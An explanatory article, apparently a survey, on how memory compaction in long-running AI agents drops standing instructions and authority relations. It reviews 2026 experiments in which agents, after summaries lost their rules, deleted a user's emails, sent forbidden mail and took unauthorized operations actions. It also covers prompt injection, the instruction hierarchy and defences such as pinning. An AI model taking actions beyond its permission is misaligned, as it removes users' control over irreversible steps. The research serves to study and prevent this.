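# Preserving causal dependencies and authority relations when compressing an agent's memory

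## What is compressed, and what later decisions need from it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Agents that work for hours or days produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around the model shortens the record of earlier work, usually by having a language model summarize it or extract memories from it. The shortened record can keep the facts but lose two relations between them: which observation a decision rests on, and who supplied a piece of content and what that entitled the agent to do. An agent that continues from such a record may publish software that its user told it to hold back, or stick with a choice after the reason for it no longer applies. Most research on preventing these losses dates from 2026, and much of it consists of preprints that have not yet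 passed peer review.

### The agent loop and the context window

On each call, a language model has only its training and the prompt, which is the text it receives. The *harness* is the code around the model or, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use the word in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, everything that executes between model calls. In each round of the agent loop, the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer prompt.

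Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes one round as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the new input at step t, Mₜ the memory, gₜ the active goals and aₜ the action. The function π is usually the language model, R reads from memory, and U updates the memory with the input, the action, the environment's feedback oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. Compression happens inside U. The updated memory affects the next action, which affects the next update, so one bad write can affect many later steps.

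The history cannot grow without limit, because a model call can hold only so many tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This limit, which covers input and output together, is called the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the prompt in OpenAI's coding agent lengthens as the conversation does, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. According to *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.6-27B has a window of 256,000 tokens, while the histories in long-context agent benchmarks run from hundreds of thousands of tokens to several million.

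Harnesses also shorten histories that would still fit in the context window. Long prompts cost more to process, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing* warns that irrelevant content degrades the model's focus. Du adds that models recall material from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than from its beginning or end. Larger windows therefore delay the need for compression but don't remove it.

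The harness shortens a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the end user. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages hold the results of programs. Many papers treat developer messages as system messages. The application, not the model, sets the role, so the label remains valid even if the message's text contains a false claim about its source.

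### Ways of shortening a history

*Truncation* deletes whole messages. Its simplest form, a sliding window, keeps the most recent turns and drops the rest. OpenAI says ChatGPT truncates very long conversations in a way that favours the newest and most relevant information, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The remaining messages keep their wording and role, but a sliding window deletes the oldest messages first, including any instructions in the opening message.

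*Masking* keeps the sequence of messages but replaces the content of old observations with placeholders. Anthropic's version, tool-result clearing, drops old results that the agent could fetch again and keeps a record that each call took place. The user's messages stay intact. A decision based on a cleared result remains in the history, but the evidence for it is missing. Fetching the result again does not always recover that evidence, since a test that failed yesterday may pass today.

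*Summarizing* replaces many messages with newly written text. Chai and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the harness asks a model to summarize the earlier history in a handoff note that covers progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. When the history outgrows the window again, the next summary condenses the previous one. Each pass discards details that occur rarely, and Du calls the result summarization drift. As an illustration rather than a measurement, the survey describes an instruction never to call the production database directly that remains in the first summary but is gone by the third.

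Masking and summarizing are both forms of *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the working context with something shorter during a task. *Consolidation* turns interaction history into lasting memory entries that later tasks can retrieve. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent stores the general statement that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. An error in a working summary may end with the task, but an error in a stored entry can return in tasks that have no access to the original conversation. The two processes can also feed each other. Shah and Kathrotia point out that extracting memories from a summary turns its paraphrasing errors into stored facts. A *compressor* is whatever performs either process, whether a model with a prompt or a fixed rule.

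### Dependency and authority in an example

In this invented example, an agent is helping to release a billing library, a package of code that other programs use to charge customers. The agent's history contains six records.

1. The user asks the agent to prepare the library for release and adds that it must not publish until the user says so.
2. A test tool returns a failure: version 2.1 does not pass its database test.
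3. The agent chooses version 2.0 because of that failure.
4. A verification tool returns a pass for version 2.0, which carries a signature made with the cryptographic key K.
5. A web page that the agent opened contains the advice that staging, a trial deployment in a copy of the real environment, is unnecessary.
6. The user gives permission to deploy version 2.0 to staging.

A *dependency* is the relation between a decision or conclusion and the observations or earlier conclusions it rests on. The choice of 2.0 depends on the failed test of 2.1, and the conclusion that 2.0 is genuine depends on K. *Authority* is what a piece of content entitles the agent to do, given who supplied it and who endorsed it. The user's "do not publish" has the authority of a *standing instruction*, a rule that stays in force until someone revokes it or its scope ends.

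A statement can be accurate and important, like the failed test result, without authorizing any action. The advice on the web page might be sound engineering, but reading it doesn't entitle the agent to go straight to publication. An authorized action may also lose its justification. If someone steals K an hour after the user approves the staging deployment, the user has not withdrawn permission, but the verification behind the deployment no longer shows that the package is genuine.

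The same decision can also involve both relations. Suppose a colleague repairs version 2.1 and it now passes the database test. The agent chose 2.0 only because 2.1 had failed that test, so it has reason to reopen the choice. But it doesn't have permission to put 2.1 on staging, because the user approved only 2.0. The agent would switch versions without asking if it had kept only the dependency, and would not notice that the choice was open again if it had kept only the permission.

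### How models rank the sources of instructions

When instructions conflict, an agent needs a rule for which one to follow. At OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *The Instruction Hierarchy* to counter attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email for the model to obey. They argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave untrusted text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it agreed with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore or refuse it otherwise.

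OpenAI's specification now ranks instructions in five levels: root rules, system instructions, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context can implicitly override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default, so an instruction inside a tool result counts as information. Users can delegate authority to such text. For example, someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. For longer autonomous work, OpenAI asks for an agreed scope that sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. This text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither entry mentions a change to the ranking.

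Under these rules, a later instruction displaces an earlier one at the same level only if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. In the six records, the permission to use staging neither contradicts the ban on publishing nor makes it irrelevant, so both remain in force, and the web page has no authority to change either.

Models follow the ranking imperfectly even when they have the full history. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the specification as a target for behaviour, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations that found the boundary brittle in proprietary models. Compression adds a separate problem because a summary puts content from several roles into one message. As *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, current methods derive an instruction's privilege from the role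 label of its message, and no single role fits a summary that mixes sources without marking them. Under OpenAI's rule, an instruction takes the authority level of the message that contains it. If the harness inserts the summary as a user message, the web page's advice gets the user's rank. If it inserts the summary as an assistant message, the user's prohibition formally loses its authority.

### Two histories with one summary

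Chai and colleagues state the general problem as follows. Let C(H) be the compressed form of a history H. Because compression is lossy, two different histories can have the same compressed form, C(H₁) = C(H₂). A model that has only the compressed form receives the same text in both cases, so it cannot recover a difference between the histories, even when the answer to a question depends on it.

The same argument applies to decisions. Let D(H, s) be the set of actions that are acceptable after history H in situation s. If C(H₁) = C(H₂), and D(H₁, s) and D(H₂, s) have no action in common, then any action a reader of the compressed text takes is wrong after at least one of the two histories. A more capable model does no better, because its input is the same in both cases.

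The condition that the two sets share no action matters because asking the user is often acceptable after either history. An agent that asks before it publishes avoids the problem, with some delay. But it needs a reason to ask, and a fluent summary gives no sign that anything is missing. If the harness archives the full history, the agent can recover the difference, but it likewise needs a reason to look it up.

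Whether compression is safe therefore depends on the decisions still to come. A compressor is safe for a set of situations if, in each one, all histories that compress to the same text have at least one acceptable action in common. Du draws a similar standard from statistics, that memory should be a *sufficient statistic* of the history, a reduced form that keeps everything needed to choose good actions. In practice, the compressor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which situations will arise. A longer summary lowers the risk, as Chai and colleagues acknowledge, but takes up more of the context window.

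Suppose a model compresses the six records into one line: "Releasing 2.0, verified and approved, staging unnecessary; next, publish." The records support much of this. The verification tool did return a pass, the user did approve something, and a web page did contain the advice about staging. A reviewer checking the line phrase by phrase against the history might object only to its last two words. For each piece of information the line has lost, the table gives an alternative history that would fit the same line and a situation in which the actual and alternative histories call for different actions.

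| Lost from the summary | Another history that fits it | Where the right actions differ |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition on publishing | The user asked for publication as soon as verification passed | At the next step: wait for the user's word, or publish |
| The scope of the approval | The user approved 2.0 for publication | At the next step: deploy to staging only, or publish |
| The reason for choosing 2.0 | The user required 2.0 because customers' systems need it | After a repair of 2.1: reopen the choice, or stay with 2.0 |
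| The reliance on key K | The signature on 2.0 came from another key | After a theft of K: verify again before deploying, or carry on |
| The source of the staging advice | The user said that staging was unnecessary | When planning the release: keep the staging step, or leave it out |

These losses cause harm at different times. Without the prohibition and the scope of the approval, the agent's next action is likely to be wrong. Such omissions are common, and Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compactors dropped most of the users' constraints. The missing link to K is harmless while K stays secure, but if K is stolen, an agent that learns of the theft cannot connect it with the word "verified". The staging advice does more damage if the harness later consolidates the line into memory. "Staging unnecessary" can then reappear in later releases with no record that its only support was a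 web page, an effect that Shah and Kathrotia call *authority collapse*.

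## Finding out which instructions a summary drops

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting and had then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. Business Insider covered the episode the same day. An incident like this cannot show on its own whether compaction removed the instruction or the agent still had it and ignored it.

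In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what compaction does to such an instruction in a similar situation. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summarization prompt. The agent then resumed from the summary and a short message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. They ran 100 sessions, one for each combination of 20 random seeds and five wordings of that message.

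The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. When the researchers reran the sessions with the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, deletions fell to 13 sessions. The omission therefore accounts for much of the harm but not all of it. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, and a reminder may not fully undo a change like that.

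### When a rule disappears before a forbidden request

The inbox experiment covers one model and one instruction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) looked for the same effect in seven models, using a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each of its nine tasks opens with a rule, continues with ordinary work until the history is long enough to compact, and ends with a request whose natural completion breaks the rule. In one task, the rule forbids email to addresses outside the company, and the last request calls for one. The request supplies all the data the agent needs, so an agent that holds back does so because of the rule, not because it lacks an address or a file. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a program checks its contents, such as the recipient's domain, so no language model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

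Chen ran every task three times per model in each of seven conditions, giving 27 episodes per model and condition and 1,323 in total. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation in the three conditions with neither an attack nor a defence.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
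| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The first column is needed to interpret the last, because many of the forbidden actions are ordinary office work, and agents that had never received the rule took them in 47% of episodes. Compaction raised violations from zero to 30%, roughly two thirds of that rate. DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction (16 episodes) than when it had no rule at all (10). Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending action look normal, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The evidence for the overall increase is stronger. In a second run, with five of the models and 54 episodes per cell, the increase was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from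 31 to 43.

Chen had a separate language model judge whether each compacted history still contained the rule. Across five models, agents never violated the rule in the 90 episodes where it had survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 episodes where it had not. Content from outside sources can also cause a summary to drop the rule, and these counts include such episodes. A cruder keyword check across all seven models found violation rates of 1% when the rule survived and 43% when it did not. The 43% is close to the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so agents whose summaries lack a rule seem to behave much as if it had never been stated.

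The judges were not very reliable. The keyword check and the language model agreed on 83% of the episodes they shared, and one of three further judges labeled every summary as having lost the rule. Random errors of this kind would shrink the difference between the two groups rather than create it, though. A more serious concern is that the rules that survive might be the ones agents find easy to follow. Chen tested for this with GLM-5.1 by editing the summary directly. The agent committed violations in 60% of episodes when the rule was removed and in none when it was put back into the same summary.

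### The summarizer and the conditions that matter

GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main run, which could mean that it acts cautiously or that it writes careful summaries. To separate these explanations, Chen had three models work from one another's summaries on the five tasks with organizational rules, with 15 episodes per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
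|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM committed violations in over half the episodes when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, so its good record came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. The table better supports the claim that the summarizer matters than the claim that the agent doesn't, because DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of episodes with one agent and 33% with another. Each cell also covers only 15 episodes, so one episode changes a figure by almost seven percentage points. Still, a developer can change how safely an agent acts by changing only the model that writes its summaries.

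Where a rule enters the conversation also matters. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was part of a tool result. Truncation that kept the oldest turn preserved the rule every time, while truncation that kept only the most recent turns led to violations in 38% of episodes.

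As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main run also used a tight word limit, so its 30% figure applies to aggressive compaction, and a harness with a looser limit may do better. Repeated compaction also increased violations, from zero without compaction to 78% after four rounds. Chen also tested components from published agent frameworks. With LangMem's summarizer, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM in 70%, so the effect isn't limited to the benchmark's own harness.

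The nine rules differ in how much they add to what a model learned in training. Five are organizational, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write in English. The other four match ordinary safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organizational rules and by 6 for the safety norms. This difference doesn't show that summaries preserved the safety norms better, because a model trained to withhold the number will do so even if the summary drops the rule. A safety test made up of generally harmful requests could therefore miss the loss of rules that an organization has to state because no model would guess them.

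### Measuring retention and compliance

A model may behave correctly even after a summary drops an instruction, so Wang and colleagues built an evaluation suite, ConPACT, that measures separately whether the summary keeps the instruction and whether the model follows it. They wrote 15 standing instructions, three for each of five kinds: which actions the model may take, what information it may reveal, what process it should follow, which of several acceptable answers it should prefer, and what form its output should have. They inserted each instruction into 50 chats with ChatGPT, 50 runs of a tool-using agent, and 50 long web-research sessions, each about 100,000 tokens long. In the standard test, the instruction appears once, in the first user message.

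*Retention* is the share of instructions still present after compaction. GPT-5.4 judged whether each instruction was present, and was told to accept paraphrases but reject vague thematic resemblance. A person labeled 50 summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts in every case.

*Compliance* is the share of cases in which a model acts as the instruction requires. To measure it, the researchers appended a request on which the instruction bears and offered two responses, of which one obeys it. A model that has never seen the instruction picks the right response about half the time, so a raw score of 60% is much less impressive than it sounds. *Effective retention* corrects for this:

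ER = (c − b) / (u − b)

Here c is compliance after compaction, b is baseline compliance when the history never contained the instruction, and the upper bound u is compliance when the instruction comes after the summary, directly before the request. If c is 0.60, b is 0.50 and u is 0.95, the agent keeps a gain of 0.10 over the baseline out of a possible 0.45, so effective retention is about 0.22. A value of 1 means that the agent complies as well as it would with a fresh reminder, and 0 means that it complies no better than if it had never received the instruction.

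The open-weight compressors all scored low. The best combination was gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on the tool-using runs, where 36% of the instructions survived and effective retention was 0.28. On the chats, the same compressor kept no instructions. A sliding window of five turns lost almost everything because the instruction was in the first turn.

With a 10,000-token history, compressors retained up to about 90% of instructions on the tool-using runs, and the share fell steadily as the history grew. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens throughout, so a longer history had to fit into the same space. An instruction's position also affected retention. For the best combination, retention on the tool-using runs rose from 36% for an instruction in the first user message to 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Of the five kinds of instruction, compressors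 retained those about process least often on average.

Users can help an instruction survive by marking it as important. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's summarization prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% on the tool-using runs. Developers can also ask the compressor to preserve every instruction that should govern later responses. On the chats, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. Both models still lost most of the instructions, which is a reason to extract instructions separately and keep them out of the summary.

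### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17% across all compressors and sources. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for real coding sessions, based on 44 sessions sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. A language model listed the constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction began, 269 in all. A judge then looked for each one in the next summary and found 81% of them. A stricter judge from another company found 75.5%.

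Part of the gap arises because the 17% averages very different results. It matches the unweighted mean of 24 results, from eight compressor settings on three sources. Two of the settings use no summarizing model and kept almost nothing. The four with open-weight models averaged about 9%. The two with GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on longer, 220,000-token histories, averaged about 50% but ranged from 7% on chats to 98% on research sessions. The 17% depends on this selection, so it isn't a reliable estimate for any particular harness.

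The instructions also differed. ConPACT's instructions appeared once, at the start of a chat history that often had nothing to do with them, since the average history joined 128 separate conversations. The instructions in SWE-chat concerned the work at hand. More than a third were feature requirements, which specify what to build. A summary can hardly describe the task without these, and only 6% were lost. Summaries dropped 36% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. But even without the feature requirements, about 74% of constraints survived, so the mix of types explains only a small part of the difference.

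Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, each within the unaltered run of the coding agent that worked on the issue. No compressor kept more than 28.6%. Natural wording and a coherent history alone therefore don't bring retention near 81%. The compressors are a likely reason for the remaining gap, because the SWE-chat sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code, while the GitHub test used open-weight models and simple rules. Selection probably also contributed, because the researchers found candidates by searching for phrases such as "do not" and "never". This favours prohibitions, which are among the constraints that the SWE-chat summaries lost most often. Neither team ran the same compressors on both sets, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

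The 81% figure is the better estimate for someone who uses a current coding agent, but it covers only one compaction. If every pass independently kept 81% of what remained, four passes would keep 0.81⁴, or 43%. The same calculation gives 77% for feature requirements and 17% for process instructions.

Successive summaries probably don't lose instructions independently, as another experiment by Salle and colleagues shows. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The harness explicitly prompted for constraints in its summaries. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, so the share still present fell from 69% to 36%. If each summary had lost rules independently at the first one's rate, less than 3% would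 have remained by the tenth. One reason for the difference is that models vary so much. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73, so some agents kept restating the rules while others lost nearly all of them early. Once a rule is gone, later summaries can't recover it unless the user repeats it or a file contains it.

### How often agents break the rules they have lost

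A lost rule does no harm until a situation arises where it applies. ConstraintRot ends every episode with such a situation, but in the coding sessions half of the lost constraints never became relevant again. Salle and colleagues found that agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up later (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Lost constraints were violated more often, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The sample of 24 lost constraints is also too small to rule out a substantial effect.

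The program-rebuilding runs were also inconclusive. Agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary omitted it and 0.3% of cases where the summary included it, a difference that chance could again explain. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it broke a rule before any compaction, typically within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps. A violation in a long task is therefore not by itself evidence that a summary caused it. The 30% figure in ConstraintRot estimates how often agents misbehave when a forbidden request follows compaction, not how often they misbehave in daily use.

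### Deletion against dilution

Violations late in a task may instead occur because long contexts weaken instructions even when nobody deletes them. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this with twelve models and no compaction. At the second turn of a scripted conversation about a software fault, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although the rule stayed in its context throughout. It included the incident number in every report.

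Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, meaning that the rule carries less weight as other text accumulates, and argues that prohibitions suffer more than requirements. But the results vary by prohibition and by model. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided the word "however" in every trial and the first person in 97%, while its compliance fell mostly on bullet points and code blocks, which are natural in a long technical report. Once a model has used bullet points, it can also imitate its own earlier answers, which Gamage acknowledges may inflate the decline. Of the four models with results for each rule, Gemma 4 hardly declined. Whether a rule against revealing passwords would fade at the same rate is untested.

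ConPACT nevertheless contains good evidence of dilution. With the full history in view and the instruction in its first message, the model complied in only 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the source. It chose the compliant response in 46% to 51% of cases without the instruction, and in 94% to nearly 100% when the instruction came directly before the request. Applying the formula for effective retention to the uncompacted history of the tool-using runs gives (0.651 − 0.461) / (0.984 − 0.461), or 0.36, compared with 0.28 after compaction by the best open-weight compressor. Most of that compressor's shortfall from 1 would therefore have occurred without compaction. On the research sessions, the full history scores 0.46 and the same compressor 0.15, so compaction accounts for a larger share of the shortfall there than on the tool-using runs.

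The balance also depends on the test method. In a smaller trial on the tool-using runs, Wang and colleagues let the model write its own response or call a tool instead of choosing between two answers. The model complied in 73% of cases with the full history, 32% after compaction and 28% when it had never received the instruction, so compaction removed nearly all of the instruction's effect.

Dilution cannot explain the change in agents' behavior when researchers restore a rule and alter little else. In Chen's edited summaries, the single added rule hardly changes the length. *The Missing Boundary*, by Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, reports a larger experiment using simulated operations tasks. Partway through each task, an unauthorized action became possible, but the agent could always finish by permitted means. One agent, for example, could prepare to return a live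 service to an earlier version but needed the release owner's approval before doing so. The harness replaced the history with a progress summary from which the researchers had deliberately omitted such limits. Across ten kinds of task and five models, agents took an unauthorized action in 62% of 250 runs with these summaries, compared with none of 250 runs with the original limits in view.

That comparison changed two things at once, because the agents with the limits also had the uncompacted history. Ying and colleagues therefore added a third version for four of the tasks, a compacted history that kept the limits. None of its 100 runs contained an unauthorized action, compared with 87 of 100 when the summary omitted the limits. In these tasks, the unauthorized actions resulted from deleting the limits rather than from shortening the history. Because the researchers omitted the limits deliberately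 and picked four tasks with high violation rates, the 87% shows what can happen when a summary loses limits, not how often compressors lose them.

Agents can also violate limits that they still have in full. In an earlier part of the same study, which used six other tasks, such agents took an unauthorized action in 9% of the runs where one was available.

Deletion and dilution therefore both occur, and the length of the history affects which one a test detects. Chen checked for dilution with an uncompacted history of only 5,900 tokens and found no violations, whereas ConPACT's histories were about 17 times as long. A larger context window would postpone deletion but allow more dilution. Repeating the instruction close to the next decision counters both, and Wang and colleagues obtained their upper bound of 94% or more this way.

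## Keeping standing instructions outside the summary

A harness *pins* an instruction by storing its exact text outside the summary and reinserting it after every compaction. Keeping the instruction then no longer depends on the summarizing model, but the harness needs another way to decide what to pin and when to unpin it.

### The procedure

1. Recognize the instruction. When a message arrives, the harness decides whether it contains a rule that outlasts the current step. Wang and colleagues have a model judge whether the rule would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later.
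2. Store its exact words with the issuer, the scope and the condition that ends it.
3. Exempt the entry from compaction. The compressor receives the conversation but has no power to rewrite the store.
4. Reinsert every active entry after each compaction, and check that all of them are in the new prompt.
5. Retire the entry when its issuer revokes or replaces it, or when its scope ends.

The exact words matter because a paraphrase can permit more than the original did. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a rule to delete release artifacts only if a verification succeeds, which a summary might turn into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". The entry also needs a fixed identifier for anything the words refer to, because "Don't touch that file" is useless once compaction has removed the message that named the file.

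### Two entries from the billing example

Suppose the user's words in record 1 were "Don't publish until I say so" and in record 6 "You can deploy 2.0 to staging". The harness would store them like this:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "Don't publish until I say so" | "You can deploy 2.0 to staging" |
| Issuer | The user | The user |
| Scope | Publishing any version of the billing library | Deploying version 2.0 to staging |
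| Ends when | The user permits publication or cancels the release | The deployment is complete or the user withdraws permission |

Record 6 is a permission, but its limits need the same protection as a prohibition because a summary can easily shorten it to "approved". After compaction the agent has both texts, so it can deploy 2.0 to staging but must then stop.

Later the user writes "Publish 2.0". The harness confirms that the text came in a user message and stores it as a new permission, which expires once 2.0 is published. On a cautious reading, the user has lifted the ban for version 2.0 only, so the harness narrows the ban in record 1 to all other versions. If someone then repairs 2.1, the agent still has to ask before publishing it. The harness should keep the original record 1, marked as replaced, with a link to the message that changed it. Otherwise a program that rereads the early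 history could pin the original ban again.

If the harness adds the permission to the conversation but doesn't update the store, then after the next compaction the prompt will contain the ban in the user's exact words and, at best, a paraphrase of the permission that lifted it. An agent that gives more weight to the exact words will refuse to do what the user has just asked for.

### Five methods compared

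Chen and Wang et al. tested five ways of preserving an instruction. Chen counted violations and Wang et al. counted retained instructions, so the figures can be compared only within each study.

| Method | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the summarizer to preserve every lasting instruction | Wang and colleagues | 25% and 38% retained on chats, with two models |
| Placing the instruction in the system message | Chen | No violations, against 40% without a defence |
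| Keeping the oldest turns | Chen | No violations |
| Pinning | Chen | No violations, against 40% without a defence |
| Extracting instructions with a separate model | Wang and colleagues | 90% retained on the same chats |

Improving the summarizing prompt is the easiest change, but the summarizing model can still omit standing instructions. OpenClaw's prompt already reserves a heading for constraints and preferences, yet gpt-oss-120b retained none of the instructions on chats with that prompt. The more explicit prompt in the table raised compliance to 66% with one summarizer and 71% with the other. Compliance was about 94% with a reminder placed directly before the request.

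In Chen's comparison, putting instructions in the system message worked as well as pinning them, but only the application's developer or operator can write to that message. A harness could copy a user's instruction there, but that would change the instruction's rank. Under OpenAI's rule that an instruction takes the level of the message containing it, "Don't publish until I say so" would become a system instruction, which a later user message could not formally lift. The harness would have to note in the copy that the instruction comes from the user, who can revoke it.

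Keeping the oldest turns succeeded because every ConstraintRot task states its rule at the start. The same method would lose record 6, which comes last.

Chen also tried a prompt telling the model to treat content from outside sources as data rather than instructions. Violations stayed at 43%. Such a prompt may help a model resist planted instructions, but it can't restore a rule that the summary dropped.

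### What agent frameworks preserve

Developers who rely on a framework's defaults need to know which messages it protects. According to documentation that Chen cites, Microsoft's Agent Framework keeps system messages during compaction. This protection doesn't cover rules in user messages or stored memories. When Chen added a summarization step to an agent built with LangGraph, a library for stateful agents, DeepSeek's violations rose from zero to 65% of 20 episodes. A buffer in AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, keeps only recent messages. It dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 episodes.

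Santos-Grueiro tested placement more systematically, using recorded histories from AutoGen and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. He placed the same policy in either a protected system message or an early ordinary message. He also varied the pressure, which is the length of the history divided by the room available for it.

AutoGen and OpenHands both preserved the protected policy at every pressure up to 3. When the policy was an ordinary message, AutoGen's token-limited context lost it in 85% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in all cases at 0.75 and above. Two OpenHands settings, one that drops old messages and one that summarizes them, preserved it up to 0.75 and lost or weakened it at 1 and above. An AutoGen setting that keeps the beginning and end of the history lost the early message in 57% of cases at a pressure of 0.5, so keeping old turns is less reliable than Chen's result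 suggests.

The replay used message lengths to calculate what each framework would keep, without running an agent on the result. The recorded histories never exceeded a pressure of 0.113, so the experiment shows what these frameworks do when space runs out but does not measure how often that happens.

### Results for pinning and for the extractor

In the main ConstraintRot run, agents with a pinned rule committed no violations in 189 episodes, or in another 189 in which outside content worked against the rule's survival. In the larger second run, the violation rate was again 0%, with a confidence interval reaching 1.4%. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

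A defence could achieve zero violations by making the agent refuse everything, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as a purchase below the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the uncompacted history. Chen suggests that an explicit rule helps the agent separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. But the difference is only about eight of 84 runs, so it is safer to conclude just that pinning did not make agents measurably less likely to complete permitted actions.

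These results apply once the right text is in the store. Each ConstraintRot task has a single, plainly worded rule, which makes recognition easy. Wang and colleagues address the harder step of finding the instruction in a long conversation. Their extractor uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to read each user message as it arrives. The model also receives the previous assistant message, to interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the list of instructions already found, to avoid duplicates. For each new instruction, the extractor stores a one-sentence restatement and a short excerpt of the user's words. The harness appends the list after each summary.

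| Source of history | Retention in the list | Compliance with the list | Compliance with a fresh reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using runs | 93.7% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research sessions | 95.1% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chats | 90.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Without the list, compliance after compaction was about 54% on all three sources, so the extractor recovered nearly all the benefit of a fresh reminder. The extractor is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history in chats that averaged 257 user messages.

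The test conditions favoured the extractor in two ways. First, the standard test introduces each instruction with "For the rest of this session", which nearly settles whether the instruction is meant to last. Instructions in ordinary conversation often leave their duration open, and the extractor may miss these because it is prompted to discard uncertain cases. Second, the test request came immediately after the list. In a long task, the text that accumulates after the list could weaken the instruction's effect again before the next compaction, unless the harness repeats the list more often than it compacts.

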